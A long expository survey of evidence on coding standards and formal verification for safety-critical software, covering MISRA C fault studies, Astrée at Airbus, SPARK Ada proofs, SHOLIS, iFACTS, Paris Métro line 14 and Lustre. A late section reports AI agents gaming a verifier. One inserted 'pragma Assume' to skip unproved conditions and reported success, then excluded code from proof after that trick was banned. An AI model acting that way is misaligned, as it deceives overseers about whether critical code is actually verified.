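Cathal Boogerd and Leon Moonen tested whether MISRA violations predict where faults later appear. *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2008) studied a driver that the chip maker NXP wrote for a small card that let phones receive digital television. *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2009) repeated the work on a component of NXP's television software. Neither development team had followed a coding standard. The researchers needed such projects because a team that followed MISRA C would already have removed most of the violations.

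They ran a checker for MISRA C:2004 on successive versions of the code and tracked each violation from one version to the next. Whenever a programmer changed or deleted a line with a violation, they checked the project's issue database to see whether the change was part of a fault repair. If it was, the violation counted as a hit. They then compared each rule's hit rate with the rate expected from picking lines at random. In the driver project, 17% of all lines were part of a repair at some point, so a rule's hit rate had to exceed 17% for the rule to help locate faults.

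| | Phone television driver | Television component |
|---|---|---|
| Period | August 2006 to June 2007 | June 2006 to April 2007 |
| Versions examined | 214 | About 40 |
| Rules with violations, out of 141 | 72 | 88 |
| Rules significantly better than chance | 9 | 10 |
| Rules with no hits | 29 | About half |

In the driver project, violations as a whole had a lower hit rate than random lines. Boogerd and Moonen sorted the rules into three groups, with hit rates of 3%, 4% and 7%. The hit rate was below Adams's 15% for 61 of the 72 rules. By Hatton's reasoning, correcting violations of those rules would add more faults than it removed, but this conclusion depends on the same doubtful value of p.

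Even nine useful rules is probably too many. For four of them, the checker found just two violations each, one of which was on a repaired line. The study's test measures how often randomly picked lines would score no higher than the rule, which is 97% of the time for these four. But two random lines would include at least one repaired line 31% of the time, so one out of two is poor evidence. Excluding these four leaves at most five useful rules.

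The television component was mostly mature code, and programmers changed only 17% of its files. Boogerd and Moonen therefore counted a rule as useful only if it also beat chance within the changed files, which eliminated 18 rules that had seemed useful across the whole project. One rule, which forbids comments that begin with two slashes, produced about 183,000 violations, well over half the total. The C standard has allowed such comments since 1999.

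The two projects came from the same company, yet different rules did well in each. The paper names one rule that succeeded in both, Rule 8.1, which requires a program to declare a function's parameter types before calling it. The paper's tables show a second, Rule 12.13, which advises against mixing `++` and `--` with other operators. By chance alone, the two lists of successful rules would be expected to share about one rule. Even Rule 9.1, against reading a variable before setting it, gave inconsistent results, with 4 hits from 15 violations in the driver and none from 38 in the television component.

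Three of the ten successful rules in the second project concern arithmetic conversions, and the opinion of an architect on the project gives these three some independent support. The architect thought violations of these rules might be related to known faults, and the team was already working to correct them. The architect considered the other successful rules less important.

The method probably undercounts hits. A repair that only adds code, such as a forgotten check on an input, changes no existing line, so it produces no hits. Violations still in the code at the end of the project count as misses, although some may mark undiscovered faults. Boogerd and Moonen also concede that correcting a violation may be less likely to introduce a fault than an average edit. They reply that half the rules had no hits, so for those rules even a very safe correction would have brought no visible gain.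 They recommend starting with a few rules that suit the project and adding others that prove good at predicting faults.

### Rules meant to prevent faults

The NXP studies compare lines within code that ignored MISRA C. They do not compare projects that followed the rules with projects that did not. Defenders of the rules can therefore answer that a preventive rule need not predict existing bugs. Bagnara and colleagues hold this view, as the previous section described, and so does Banks, the chairman of the MISRA C working group. Asked on a system-safety mailing list why anyone still considered MISRA C relevant, Banks (2018) answered in *New paper on MISRA C* that it helps people prevent the causes of problems instead of fixing the problems later.

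The rule that the body of a loop must have braces shows how this could work. Suppose a programmer writes a loop with one line in its body, and a colleague later adds another:

```c
for (wheel = 0; wheel < 4; wheel++)
    release_brake(wheel);
    check_speed(wheel);
```

The indentation makes both calls look like part of the loop, but without braces only the first is. The program releases all four brakes, numbered 0 to 3, and then checks the speed of wheel 4, which does not exist. Before the colleague's change, the code broke the rule but worked correctly. In NXP's driver project, the checker found 277 violations of this rule, and about 1% of them were hits. Such a low rate is consistent with a rule that prevents a rare mistake, but also with a useless rule.

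Undefined behaviour raises a similar difficulty. An oversized shift may give the intended result for years, until the team changes its processor or compiler. A project history of less than a year is unlikely to include the failure, even if the violation was dangerous.

The preventive claim is testable, though at some expense. A company could have several teams write the same controller, half of them following MISRA C from the start, and run the same tests on every version. New programmers would then make the same changes to each version, since many of the rules are supposed to help with maintenance. If prevention works, the MISRA versions should have fewer faults, especially of the kinds that the rules address. To estimate q, researchers could take edits made only to satisfy the checker and count how many needed a later repair. For undefined behaviour, they could compile old code with a new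 compiler and see whether the failures occur at the violations.

Such a trial should record how serious each fault is, because a lower fault count does not guarantee a safer system. *New paper on MISRA C* (Sherwood, 2018) quotes a message in which Olwen Morgan gives the example of an airliner that will not power up, which is unreliable but safe because it stays on the tarmac.

Comparing whole projects addresses the question more directly than comparing lines. Boogerd and Moonen describe a 2006 study by W. Basalaj of Programming Research, which made the checker QA C++. Basalaj ranked 18 projects by their warnings and by their known faults. For 12 types of warning, projects with more warnings also tended to have more faults. But the checker had nearly 900 types, so some correlations would appear by chance, and Basalaj's paper did not discuss the types for which projects with more warnings tended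 to have fewer faults.

MISRA has since rewritten many of the guidelines that Hatton and the NXP studies examined, so their figures may not apply to the current edition. Some recent work measures compliance instead of faults, which does not establish whether the code works. For example, *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) counts violations of MISRA's 2008 rules for C++ in checksum code written by Gemini, ChatGPT and other models. Two of the violations are on the line `crc = (crc << 1) ^ 0x07`, a standard step in computing such a checksum.

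The evidence so far is a good reason not to correct every violation in old, working code, but it supports much weaker conclusions about writing new code to follow the rules.

### Proving the absence of run-time errors at Airbus

The second claimed benefit is easier to test, because one can run an analyser and count its false alarms. The best-known results come from Astrée, a sound analyser for C that researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing in 2001. It tries to prove that a program has no run-time errors.

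In its simplest form, the method computes a range of possible values for each variable at each point in the program. If the range of a divisor includes 0, the tool raises an alarm. The ranges may be too wide but never too narrow, which keeps the analysis sound. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives an example like this:

```c
B = (X == 0);
/* ... */
if (!B) {
    Y = 1 / X;
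}
```

The division is safe because it happens only when `X` is not 0. A tool that records only that `X` may be 0 and that `B` may be true or false will raise a false alarm. Astrée avoids this by also tracking how `B` and `X` are related. This pattern is very common in flight-control code because engineers draw diagrams of the control system and a program translates them into C, often storing the result of a test in one place and using it in another.

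In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) describe developing Astrée on a program of 132,000 lines with about 10,000 global variables. They chose code that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. Their earlier, more general analyser raised 1,200 alarms on the main program. After they extended it to handle Boolean tests, digital filters and other features of control software, 11 remained, and only 3 on some versions of the program. According to the École Normale Supérieure, Astrée analysed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines, in November 2003. It raised no alarms and took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. Airbus used the tool on the A380's flight-control code before that aircraft first flew in April 2005.

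Airbus engineers later showed that they could do most of this work themselves. Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, report on a control program of about 200,000 lines, for which each run took six hours:

| Stage | Alarms |
|---|---|
| First run | 467 |
| After the tool's developers added an option for more careful estimates of ranges in loops | 327 |
| After an engineer told the tool to treat each position in an interpolation table separately | 11 |
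| Final result | 0 |

The interpolation function divided by the difference between two neighbouring table entries. Neighbouring entries always differed, but Astrée had merged all the positions, so it could not rule out a difference of 0. The engineer's instruction made Astrée check each pair of neighbours rather than assume they differed, and the alarms disappeared.

At least one of the last 11 alarms was genuine. The program checked that neither of two hardware registers was too small, then read both again and divided by their sum. Hardware can change a register between reads, so nothing in the program ruled out division by 0.

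Engineers have to resolve every alarm because one error can hide another. If a program might write outside an array, Astrée reports this and then analyses only the runs in which the write stayed inside. In the other runs, the bad write could set another variable to 0 and cause a later division by zero, which Astrée would not report. A less precise tool would produce too many alarms to resolve. The École Normale Supérieure calculates that false alarms on 1% of operations would produce 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. According to Cousot (2007), the primary flight-control software had grown to a million lines by the A380.

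The Airbus code uses a small part of C, without recursion or dynamic memory allocation, and it uses pointers only to let a function work on its caller's variables. Blanchet and colleagues explain that without recursion, the tool can analyse a function afresh for each call, as if the programmer had copied its code there. MISRA C also forbids recursion and dynamic allocation, but it allows many more uses of pointers. Bagnara and colleagues quote Astrée's developers, who wrote in 2007 that such restrictions "can considerably help the efficiency and precision of the static analysis."

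This evidence supports restricted languages in general more than it supports MISRA C, and it does not show how much the restrictions contributed. The fall from 1,200 alarms to 11 came from changes to the tool, since the code was already restricted when the first analyser was run. The restrictions made a precise analysis feasible, but the researchers still had to build a tool for one family of programs. When Delmas and Souyris tried Astrée on an avionics program at the edge of that family, which reformatted messages between systems, they had to change the tool further to remove one false alarm.

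Airbus also has less restricted code, for which the researchers developed a second analyser, AstréeA. *AstréeA* describes programs in which about a dozen threads (sequences of instructions that run side by side) communicate through shared memory. *INS*, a project summary from the French research funding agency ANR, reports that after four years the tool could analyse an entire program of 1.6 million lines, "albeit with many alarms". The contrast fits the claim that restrictions help, but this program was also several times larger and its analyser newer.

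Even a result of zero alarms depends on the information engineers give the tool. At Airbus they supplied the range of every hardware input and wrote stand-ins for functions the tool could not read, and a wrong range could invalidate the proof. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, add that a program without run-time errors is not necessarily safe. For example, a controller can compute the wrong rudder angle without causing a run-time error such as division by zero.

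## How SPARK Ada removes the features that block proof

Astrée works out the possible values of every variable from the code alone, and its developers had to adapt it to one family of programs. SPARK requires more work from the programmer, who writes a contract for each important piece of code. The language omits or limits the Ada features that would prevent a tool from checking the code against its contract.

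The work behind SPARK began at the University of Southampton in the mid-1980s, after a team there had some success verifying a subset of Pascal. Chapman, Dross and colleagues (2024) write in *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* that the team wanted results that hold for every compiler and processor, few enough false alarms for industrial use, and a way to check part of a program before the rest exists. The team chose Ada because C relies so heavily on pointers that verification tools seemed unable to handle it. Ada also lets a programmer declare a type such as `Percent`, with a range of 0 to 100, so the tool starts with useful limits on a variable's value.

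SPARK has no undefined behaviour, and a program's result never depends on, for example, the order in which the compiler evaluates an expression. The oversized shift that made the first section's controller ignore its 32 sensors is harmless in Ada, where shifting a 32-bit number left by 32 places gives 0 on every processor.

### Features that would break a proof

The proof tool goes through a procedure statement by statement, tracking what it has established about each variable. When the procedure calls another, the tool normally relies on the called procedure's contract rather than its code. *Language Restrictions*, part of the manual from AdaCore, which develops the current tools, explains which Ada features would interfere with this analysis.

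*Aliasing* means that two names refer to the same memory. After an assignment to one variable, the tool keeps everything it knew about the others, which is a mistake if one of them is the same variable under another name. Consider this procedure, where `Throttle` is a global variable:

```ada
procedure Emergency_Stop (Brake : out Percent) is
begin
   Brake    := 100;
   Throttle := 0;
end Emergency_Stop;
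```

A sensible contract would guarantee that `Brake` is 100 and `Throttle` is 0 after the call, and the proof is easy. But if a programmer calls `Emergency_Stop (Throttle)` by mistake, the contract implies that `Throttle` is both 100 and 0. SPARK rejects this call because every statement follows from a contradiction, so the tool could otherwise prove false claims about the code that comes after it.

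*Side effects in expressions* would make it wrong for the tool to put function calls into formulas, because a mathematical function always has the same value for the same inputs. If `Next_Reading` fetches a new sensor value on each call, `Next_Reading = Next_Reading` can be false, but a prover will accept it as true. SPARK therefore doesn't let ordinary functions change anything outside themselves. A programmer can mark a function as having side effects, but may then call it only on the right-hand side of an assignment, where the tool can treat the call as a separate step.

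A *backward `goto`* can create a loop without a loop statement. Proofs about loops require induction, so the tool must identify each loop, and the programmer must state a property that holds on every pass. SPARK allows only forward `goto` statements, which cannot create loops.

*Functions that might not terminate* can satisfy an impossible contract. Suppose a function's contract requires it to return an integer that is larger than itself, and its code loops forever. The function never returns a wrong answer, so a proof that checks only the answers will succeed. The proof tool would then assume this impossible result wherever the function appears in a formula. SPARK requires ordinary functions to finish for every input that their precondition allows. A procedure may run forever, as the main loop of a controller has to.

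AdaCore gives more practical reasons for some other limits. SPARK excludes controlled types, for which the compiler inserts hidden calls, because if a proof about a hidden call failed, the tool would have no line of source code to report. Generic code is a template that programmers fill in with particular types. The tool analyses only the filled-in versions, because analysing the template itself would require very long contracts.

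In the 1990s, SPARK also excluded recursion, generics, exception handlers and all pointers. Its designers have since restored these features in some form, but lost a guarantee about memory by doing so. The old language let a tool calculate the most memory a program could need, which made it possible to guarantee that the program would not run out. According to AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, the current tools cannot prove this. A team that needs the old guarantee has to ban recursion and dynamic allocation itself and calculate the worst-case memory use separately.

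### Ownership of pointers

Pointers are the hardest feature to reconcile with a ban on aliasing, because copying a pointer creates a second name for the same memory. SPARK had no pointers until 2019. Embedded programmers could manage without them, since Ada can pass large arrays to procedures and place a variable at a fixed hardware address without pointers. But they could not build lists or trees that grow as the program runs.

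The solution came from Rust, which had popularised the idea of *ownership*. At any time, only one pointer may give access to a piece of memory that the program can change. An assignment moves this right from one pointer to another:

```ada
A := new Integer'(1);
B := A;
B.all := 2;
A.all := 3;   -- rejected
```

The first line reserves memory for an integer, sets it to 1 and makes `A` point to it. The second moves ownership to `B`. The program may not then read or write the integer through `A`, so GNATprove, the SPARK analysis tool, rejects the last line. Without this rule, the tool might still treat `A` as pointing to a 1 after the program has changed it to 2 through `B`.

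A pointer can also *borrow* the memory. The original owner cannot use the memory until the borrowing ends, then gets it back automatically. Several pointers may *observe* the same memory if none of them changes it, and the owner can read but not write while they are observing.

With these rules, the tool can treat a pointer as an optional value, which is either empty or contains data. Chapman and colleagues report that the resulting formulas are similar to those for programs without pointers and are no harder for the provers. The rules still exclude some ordinary data structures, such as doubly linked lists, where each element has pointers from both its neighbours and so has no single owner. Even a loop that sets every element of a simple list to zero needs care, because it has to borrow the list and its proof has to refer to the values the list will have when the borrowing ends.

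SPARK also lets programmers convert an integer into certain kinds of pointer, which MISRA's Rule 11.4 forbids. GNATprove then warns that it is assuming that the address holds valid data of the right type and that no other name refers to that data in a way that would invalidate the proof. Someone has to confirm both assumptions by other means, as with the brake valve's address under MISRA C.

### Flow analysis

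GNATprove analyses a program in two ways. *Flow analysis* traces which variables each piece of code reads and writes. It checks that the program sets every variable before reading it, and that the code agrees with any reads and writes that the programmer has declared:

```ada
procedure Set_Brake (Pedal : in Percent; Pressure : out Percent)
  with Global  => (Input => Mode),
       Depends => (Pressure => (Pedal, Mode));
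```

Under the `Global` contract, the procedure may read the global variable `Mode` but not change it, and it may not use any other global variable. The `Depends` contract requires the final value of `Pressure` to depend on both `Pedal` and `Mode`. If someone later makes the procedure read the vehicle's speed, GNATprove will report the mismatch. These contracts don't specify how the pressure depends on the pedal, though, so a procedure that brakes harder when the driver presses less could pass.

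Flow analysis considers the paths through a program but not the values of its variables. It resembles the definite assignment check that Bagnara and colleagues recommend for C. It can raise the same kind of false alarm, but it always produces a result.

Amey (2002), in *Correctness By Construction*, describes a fault that this analysis found in software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. In Amey's simplified version, a function decides whether an alarm bell should ring in the cockpit. It sets its answer for warnings and advisories but not for a third kind of alert, cautions. For a caution, it returns whatever is in memory, which the compiler usually interprets as "true". That was the right answer in the test, so the function nearly always behaved correctly. Engineers spent a week testing the original module without finding the cause. After they converted it to SPARK,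 they found the fault in 20 minutes.

### From a contract to a verification condition

The other analysis is *proof*. GNATprove turns the code and its contracts into *verification conditions*, logical formulas that together imply that the code meets its contracts. It passes them to automatic provers, mostly *SMT solvers*, which are programs that reason about formulas containing arithmetic, arrays and similar data. A small procedure is enough to show the steps:

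```ada
procedure Increment (X : in out Integer) is
begin
   X := X + 1;
end Increment;
```

With 32-bit integers, the largest value of `X` is 2,147,483,647. The addition must not go beyond it, so GNATprove generates the condition that for every possible integer X,

X + 1 ≤ 2,147,483,647

This is false for exactly one value, X = 2,147,483,647. The provers cannot prove the condition, and GNATprove reports a possible overflow, often with the offending value as a counterexample. The programmer can repair the procedure by adding a contract to its declaration:

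```ada
procedure Increment (X : in out Integer)
  with Pre  => X < Integer'Last,
       Post => X = X'Old + 1;
```

`Pre` is the *precondition*, which must hold before the call, and `Integer'Last` is the largest integer. The verification condition becomes:

X < 2,147,483,647 implies X + 1 ≤ 2,147,483,647

This is true for every integer, because an integer below 2,147,483,647 is at most 2,147,483,646.

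`Post` is the *postcondition*, which must hold after the code runs, and `X'Old` is the value that `X` had at the start. A tool can check the postcondition by working backwards through the code. The assignment sets `X` to `X + 1`, so the postcondition holds at the end if `X + 1 = X'Old + 1` holds at the start. It does, because `X` equals `X'Old` at the start.

The precondition has moved the problem to the callers. At each call, GNATprove generates a new condition to show that the precondition holds:

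```ada
if Count < 100 then
   Increment (Count);
end if;
```

Here the condition is that `Count < 100` implies `Count < 2,147,483,647`, which is true. Without the `if`, the proof would fail unless something else limited `Count`. After the call, the tool can infer from the postcondition that `Count` has gone up by 1. Without the postcondition, it could normally assume only the new value's type. However, if a private procedure has no contract, the tool can copy the procedure's code into the caller.

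Loops need one more kind of statement. The following loop clears part of an array of sensor readings:

```ada
for J in First .. Last loop
   Readings (J) := 0;
   pragma Loop_Invariant
     (for all K in First .. J => Readings (K) = 0);
end loop;
```

The *loop invariant* states that every reading from `First` up to the current position is 0. GNATprove proves this for the first pass. It then assumes that the invariant holds on some pass and proves that it holds on the next. Together the two steps cover any number of passes, so when the loop ends, all the readings from `First` to `Last` are 0. To prove that the loop doesn't change the other readings, GNATprove needs a similar statement about them. It can generate this one itself, but in harder cases the programmer has to write it.

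When the provers cannot prove a true condition, the programmer adds intermediate steps to the code until the proof succeeds. These steps may need extra variables and procedures, which programmers mark as *ghost code*. The tool checks that ghost code cannot affect the real program, so the compiler can leave it out. Contracts are ordinary Ada expressions, so a team can run them as checks during testing before trying to prove them.

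### Levels of assurance

A team doesn't have to prove everything. AdaCore describes levels of increasing effort, and the first, Stone, requires only that the code obey the rules of the subset. The examples below come from Chapman and colleagues. The Eurofighter work was done long before the levels were named.

| Level | What the team establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The program sets variables before reading them and uses data as declared | The most critical systems of the Eurofighter Typhoon, in the early 1990s |
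| Silver | No run-time errors | iFACTS, a British air traffic control system |
| Gold | Chosen safety or security properties | SPARKNaCl, a cryptographic library |
| Platinum | Contracts that fully specify what the code should do | The most critical part of SHOLIS, a system for landing helicopters on ships |

The Eurofighter developers stopped at what is now Bronze because the provers and computers of the time could not do much more. AdaCore now recommends Silver as the default for critical software. At that level a team can compile the program without run-time checks, because it has proved that the checks would never fail. SPARKNaCl, a rewrite of a small C library, produces a digital signature more than three times as fast as the original on one 32-bit processor, partly because the proofs made some optimisations possible.

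A team moves from Silver to Gold by writing contracts about what the program should do. GNATprove treats these like any other contracts, so the team doesn't need a different tool or setting. For instance, engineers might prove that an alarm sounds whenever a sensor reading leaves its safe range.

### Proof and testing on SHOLIS

SHOLIS tells a ship's crew whether conditions are within the limits for a helicopter to take off or land, and raises an alarm if they are not. Praxis Critical Systems wrote the software in a project that began in 1993, the year before the company took over SPARK's original developer. The engineers specified the software in Z, a mathematical notation, and proved properties of the specification before proving the SPARK code. The program had 27,000 lines of Ada declarations and statements, 54,000 lines of flow contracts and 20,000 lines for proof.

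King, Hammond and colleagues (2000), in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, report that the code produced about 9,000 verification conditions. Of these, 5,900 concerned run-time errors and 3,100 functions and safety. The tools of the time proved 6,800 (76%) automatically, and engineers dealt with the rest, mostly using an interactive proof tool.

The project recorded 330 faults and took 19 person-years. The percentages for each phase in the table below come from *Fault Breakdown*, a University of Texas page about the project. The last column combines these percentages with the two totals.

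| Phase | Share of faults found | Share of effort | Faults found per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Z specification | 16% | 2.5% | 111 |
| System validation test | 21.5% | 9.5% | 39 |
| Integration test | 1.25% | 1% | 22 |
| Proof of the SPARK code | 5.25% | 4.5% | 20 |
| Acceptance test | 1.25% | 1.5% | 14 |
| Unit test | 15.75% | 25% | 11 |

Proof of the Z specification, which did not involve SPARK, was by far the most efficient phase at finding faults. It also came first, when there were more faults left to find, but King and colleagues give a better comparison between two groups of engineers who worked on the specification at the same time and with similar effort. Those proving its properties found 50 faults in it, and those studying it to write test cases found four.

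Code proof found faults at almost twice the rate of unit testing, although much of the unit testing came first and had already removed many faults. But that rate is based on only about 17 faults, and most were run-time errors that would occur only in very unlikely circumstances. Unit testing found faults that could have shown up in normal use, including two in critical calculations where SPARK could not reason precisely about rounding. King and colleagues checked a sample of the other faults that unit testing found and concluded that code proof would have found them too if it had come earlier.

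Code proof did find a serious fault. The engineers were trying to prove that the main loop always preserved a safety property, and found a path on which it did not. A developer then put the system into an invalid state by pressing a few buttons at the test installation.

Three of the paper's four authors worked for Praxis. They acknowledge that a single commercial project is not an experiment and that they had not analysed how severe the faults were. The results support using both proof and testing, and they are better evidence for proving specifications than for proving code.

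### The C-130J, iFACTS and NVIDIA

Lockheed used SPARK for the main mission computer software of the C-130J, about 200,000 lines of code. According to *SPARK*, a Praxis Critical Systems brochure about the project, Lockheed reported that testing for civil certification cost less than a fifth of the industry norm. After certification, Aerosystems International examined all the aircraft's software for the British Ministry of Defence. It found one tenth as many remaining errors in the SPARK code as in ordinary Ada, and one tenth as many in the Ada as in C.

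Taken together, these figures would make SPARK code a hundred times better than C, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the language, because different subcontractors had written different systems with different methods, and Lockheed had also introduced precise tables of requirements and reusable templates. The brochure gives ratios without the fault counts behind them. It states that the SPARK code had gone through only the simplest analysis before certification, so any benefit from SPARK came from the subset and flow analysis, not from proof.

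The evidence from iFACTS is easier to interpret, because it concerns what the tools proved. The system predicts the paths of aircraft and warns air traffic controllers of conflicts, and it went into service in England in November 2011. Chapman and colleagues put it at more than 200,000 lines of SPARK, with over 120,000 verification conditions for freedom from run-time errors. Chapman (2015), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 16*, gives exact figures for one larger build:

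| How the condition was settled | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 151,026 | 98.76% |
| Automatically, after engineers supplied extra lemmas | 1,701 | 1.11% |
| By human review | 200 | 0.13% |
| Total | 152,927 | 100% |

A *lemma* here is a reusable rule that engineers add to the prover. The share proved automatically is well above the 76% on SHOLIS, but SHOLIS also included conditions about what the program should do, which are usually harder to prove. Of SHOLIS's run-time checks alone, 84% were proved automatically.

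Proving the whole program took three hours, or about 15 minutes after a small change, according to an earlier message from Chapman quoted in Bishop (2015), *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 5*. Developers therefore ran the proof before committing any change. This is good evidence that Silver is practical for a large program. The proof covers only run-time errors, so it does not show that iFACTS predicts the right flight paths.

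NVIDIA began using SPARK in 2019 for selected firmware, the software built into its chips and devices. Several of its teams now use the language, for example in code that checks firmware is authentic before it runs and in device drivers for cars. Chapman and colleagues treat this as Gold-level work but report no fault counts or costs for it, so this example shows little beyond adoption.

### The B method on the Paris Métro

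On SHOLIS, engineers translated the Z specification into SPARK contracts by hand. Railway engineers have long used the *B method*, which also covers this step with proof. They start with an abstract model of what the software must do, for example that two trains never occupy the same section of track. They then replace it with increasingly detailed models, proving that each one is consistent with the one before. The last model must be in *B0*, a subset of B that contains only what a translator can turn directly into a language such as Ada or C. A statement like "choose any free platform" is acceptable in an early model, but B0 requires an exact procedure for choosing one.

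The best-known example is the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in October 1998. Matra Transport used B for the safety-critical software, generated about 86,000 lines of Ada from the final models, and reported no faults in this code in later testing or early service. There was no version without B for comparison, but the result shows that engineers can carry proof from an abstract safety requirement down to code for a real railway.

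### The cost of writing and maintaining proofs

At the higher levels, the proof can be much larger than the program. Chapman and colleagues report that a sorting algorithm needed about as much ghost code as ordinary code. Two libraries needed far more:

| Library | Contracts, relative to program size | Ghost code, relative to program size |
|---|---|---|
| Red-black trees, a structure for searching sorted data | 2 times | 5 times |
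| Arithmetic on very large integers | 0.1 times | 5 times |

The arithmetic library shows that a short specification can need a long proof. Somebody has to write and maintain the ghost code even though it never runs in the finished product.

A proof can also stop working even though the program is correct. SPARK uses several provers because each is good at different conditions, and in proofs with a lot of ghost code, many conditions can be proved by only one of them. A change elsewhere in the code or a new version of that prover may then leave a condition unproved. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026), written from a practitioner's point of view, reports that new provers make many proofs easier but some harder, and that finding which small change broke a proof can take a long time.

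One cause is that a prover has too many facts to search through. A talk by SPARK developers, *Managing the Proof Context in SPARK* (2026), covers automatic and manual ways to give each prover fewer facts. Control software uses a lot of floating-point arithmetic, multiplication of variables and division, all of which remain difficult for provers.

### Contracts and proofs written by language models

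Language models have already made this work much easier. In *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, Cramer and McIntyre (2025) removed some of the annotations needed for proof, such as loop invariants, from 16 SPARK programs and asked GPT-4o to restore them. Given several attempts and GNATprove's error messages, the model succeeded in 50.7% of the benchmark cases.

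By the summer of 2026, AI agents were writing whole programs and their proofs. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) used agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to write security software, including encryption and the protocols that protect internet connections. Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, gave the agents general direction but wrote no code, contracts or proofs for them. GNATprove proved all 49,280 verification conditions in the software, including 5,039 for a data structure that a person had written.

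Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agent on one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM. A junior SPARK developer had needed 40 times as long (about six weeks, or 240 working hours) for a comparable program and proof. Philipp lowers the ratio to 20 after allowing for review and for preparing the agents' instructions, and calls this single comparison illustrative. The comparison also covers only a Silver-level proof. The agents proved full correctness for some simpler parts, such as the AES cipher, but for none of the communication protocols.

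Small models can do some of this work too. The forum post *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* (2026) reports that an open model with 30 billion parameters, running on a desktop computer, solved 25 of 26 tasks that involved writing code to a given specification. Larger programs are harder. In one project at AdaCore, an agent at first made little progress with Silver proofs, partly because the code's structure was unsuitable for proof. In another, with a simulated rover, an AdaCore engineer's agent completed the Silver proofs by itself and wrote the Gold contracts, but had mixed success proving them.

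Agents also cheated. When Philipp's agent could not prove some conditions in its first encryption program, it inserted `pragma Assume`, which makes the prover accept a statement without proof, and reported success. Philipp banned this use in the agent's instructions. The agent then excluded code from proof in many places, using a setting that some code legitimately needs. Philipp could not ban the setting completely, so a person had to review each use. The benchmark's checker rejects both tricks automatically, which is easier in small tasks where no code has a good reason to use them.

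Some faults survived even though GNATprove proved every verification condition. The FrodoKEM program packed two bits of a message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Standard test data exposed the mistake. In another program, the agent swapped two inputs in the formula for deriving encryption keys. The connection appeared to work until the program exchanged its first encrypted message with an independent implementation. No contract described the correct formula, so GNATprove had nothing to check the code against.

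### Consistent specifications and the real world

A specification can undermine a proof by contradicting itself or by failing to match the world in which the software runs. John Rushby, a computer scientist who studied the use of proof in critical systems, identified both problems in a 1993 report that Chapman and colleagues cite.

Like aliasing, a contradiction is dangerous because anything follows from it. Suppose a program reads its speed from a driver written in assembly language. GNATprove cannot analyse the driver, so it relies on the contract the engineers wrote for the driver. If one line of that contract guarantees a speed below 200 and a later edit adds a line guaranteeing a speed above 300, every condition after the call becomes provable, including false ones.

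Contradictions do occur in practice, and attempts at proof can uncover them. On SHOLIS, King and colleagues classified 32 faults that engineers found while proving when each operation in the Z specification could take place. Eleven were contradictions, such as overlapping cases that required different behaviour. In another six, the operation made sense but did not do what the requirements called for. The engineers noticed these six because they had to understand each operation precisely to write its proof, not because a formula exposed them. A team may lose this benefit if an AI agent writes the proofs.

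Proof offers less protection when the specification does not match the world. Suppose the engineers correct the contract so that the speed is always between 0 and 200, but the sensor sends 65,535 when its cable comes loose. GNATprove can show that the rest of the program has no run-time errors for speeds up to 200, and the team may then compile it without run-time checks, as the SHOLIS team did. If the cable then comes loose, the program will use 65,535 as a speed, without the check that might have caught it.

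## How Lustre and SCADE guarantee bounded time and memory

Lustre's compiler accepts only programs that have fixed limits on memory and on the time each pass of the control loop takes, provided that any C functions they call have such limits too. Engineers get both guarantees without writing a contract or a proof, but they have to describe the controller as a set of equations, without pointers, recursion or open-ended loops. A SPARK team that needs a guaranteed memory limit has to work it out separately.

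### Time as a series of steps

Lustre belongs to a family of *synchronous* languages, which treat time as a numbered series of steps. In each step the program reads its inputs, computes its outputs and updates a memory of fixed size, its state. The whole program therefore amounts to an initial state and one function f, which runs once per step:

(outputₙ, stateₙ₊₁) = f(inputₙ, stateₙ)

Programmers write as if a step took no time. The inputs of a step arrive together and stay fixed until the step ends. This prevents the kind of fault Astrée found at Airbus, where a hardware register could change between two reads.

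A real processor takes time to compute each step, so engineers check the assumption afterwards. *Programming Embedded Systems with Lustre*, by Bourke and Pouzet, describes the usual method. A tool calculates the *worst-case execution time*, an upper limit on how long one step can take on the chosen processor, and engineers confirm that it is shorter than the time between the start of one step and the start of the next. If a controller reads its sensors every 10 milliseconds and the slowest possible step takes 6, every step finishes before the next one begins.

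Because the two questions are separate, an engineer can work out what the program does at step 50 without knowing the processor's speed, and only has to repeat the timing check when moving the program to another processor.

### Equations over streams

Every variable in Lustre is a stream. The equation `z = x + y` means that zₙ = xₙ + yₙ at every step n, and the constant `2` is the stream 2, 2, 2 and so on. Every variable except the inputs has exactly one equation. The order of the equations makes no difference because an equation is always true, unlike an assignment in C, which takes effect when the program reaches it.

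Two operators give a program its memory:

- `pre x` is the value of `x` at the previous step. The first step has no previous value, so the result there is *nil*, which stands for whatever happens to be in memory.
- `x -> y` equals `x` at the first step and `y` at every later one.

Together, the operators `->` and `pre` can define a stream from its own earlier values. For example, `n = 0 -> 1 + pre n` gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

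A *node* is a reusable block of equations, similar to a function but with its own memory. This one turns on an alarm after three faulty readings in a row:

```
node alarm(fault : bool) returns (on : bool);
var count, last : int;
let
  on    = count >= 3;
  count = if fault then last + 1 else 0;
  last  = 0 -> pre count;
tel
```

`count` is the number of consecutive faults up to now, and `last` is what `count` was one step earlier. With T for true and F for false, a run might look like this:

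| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fault` | F | T | T | F | T | T | T | T | F |
| `last` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
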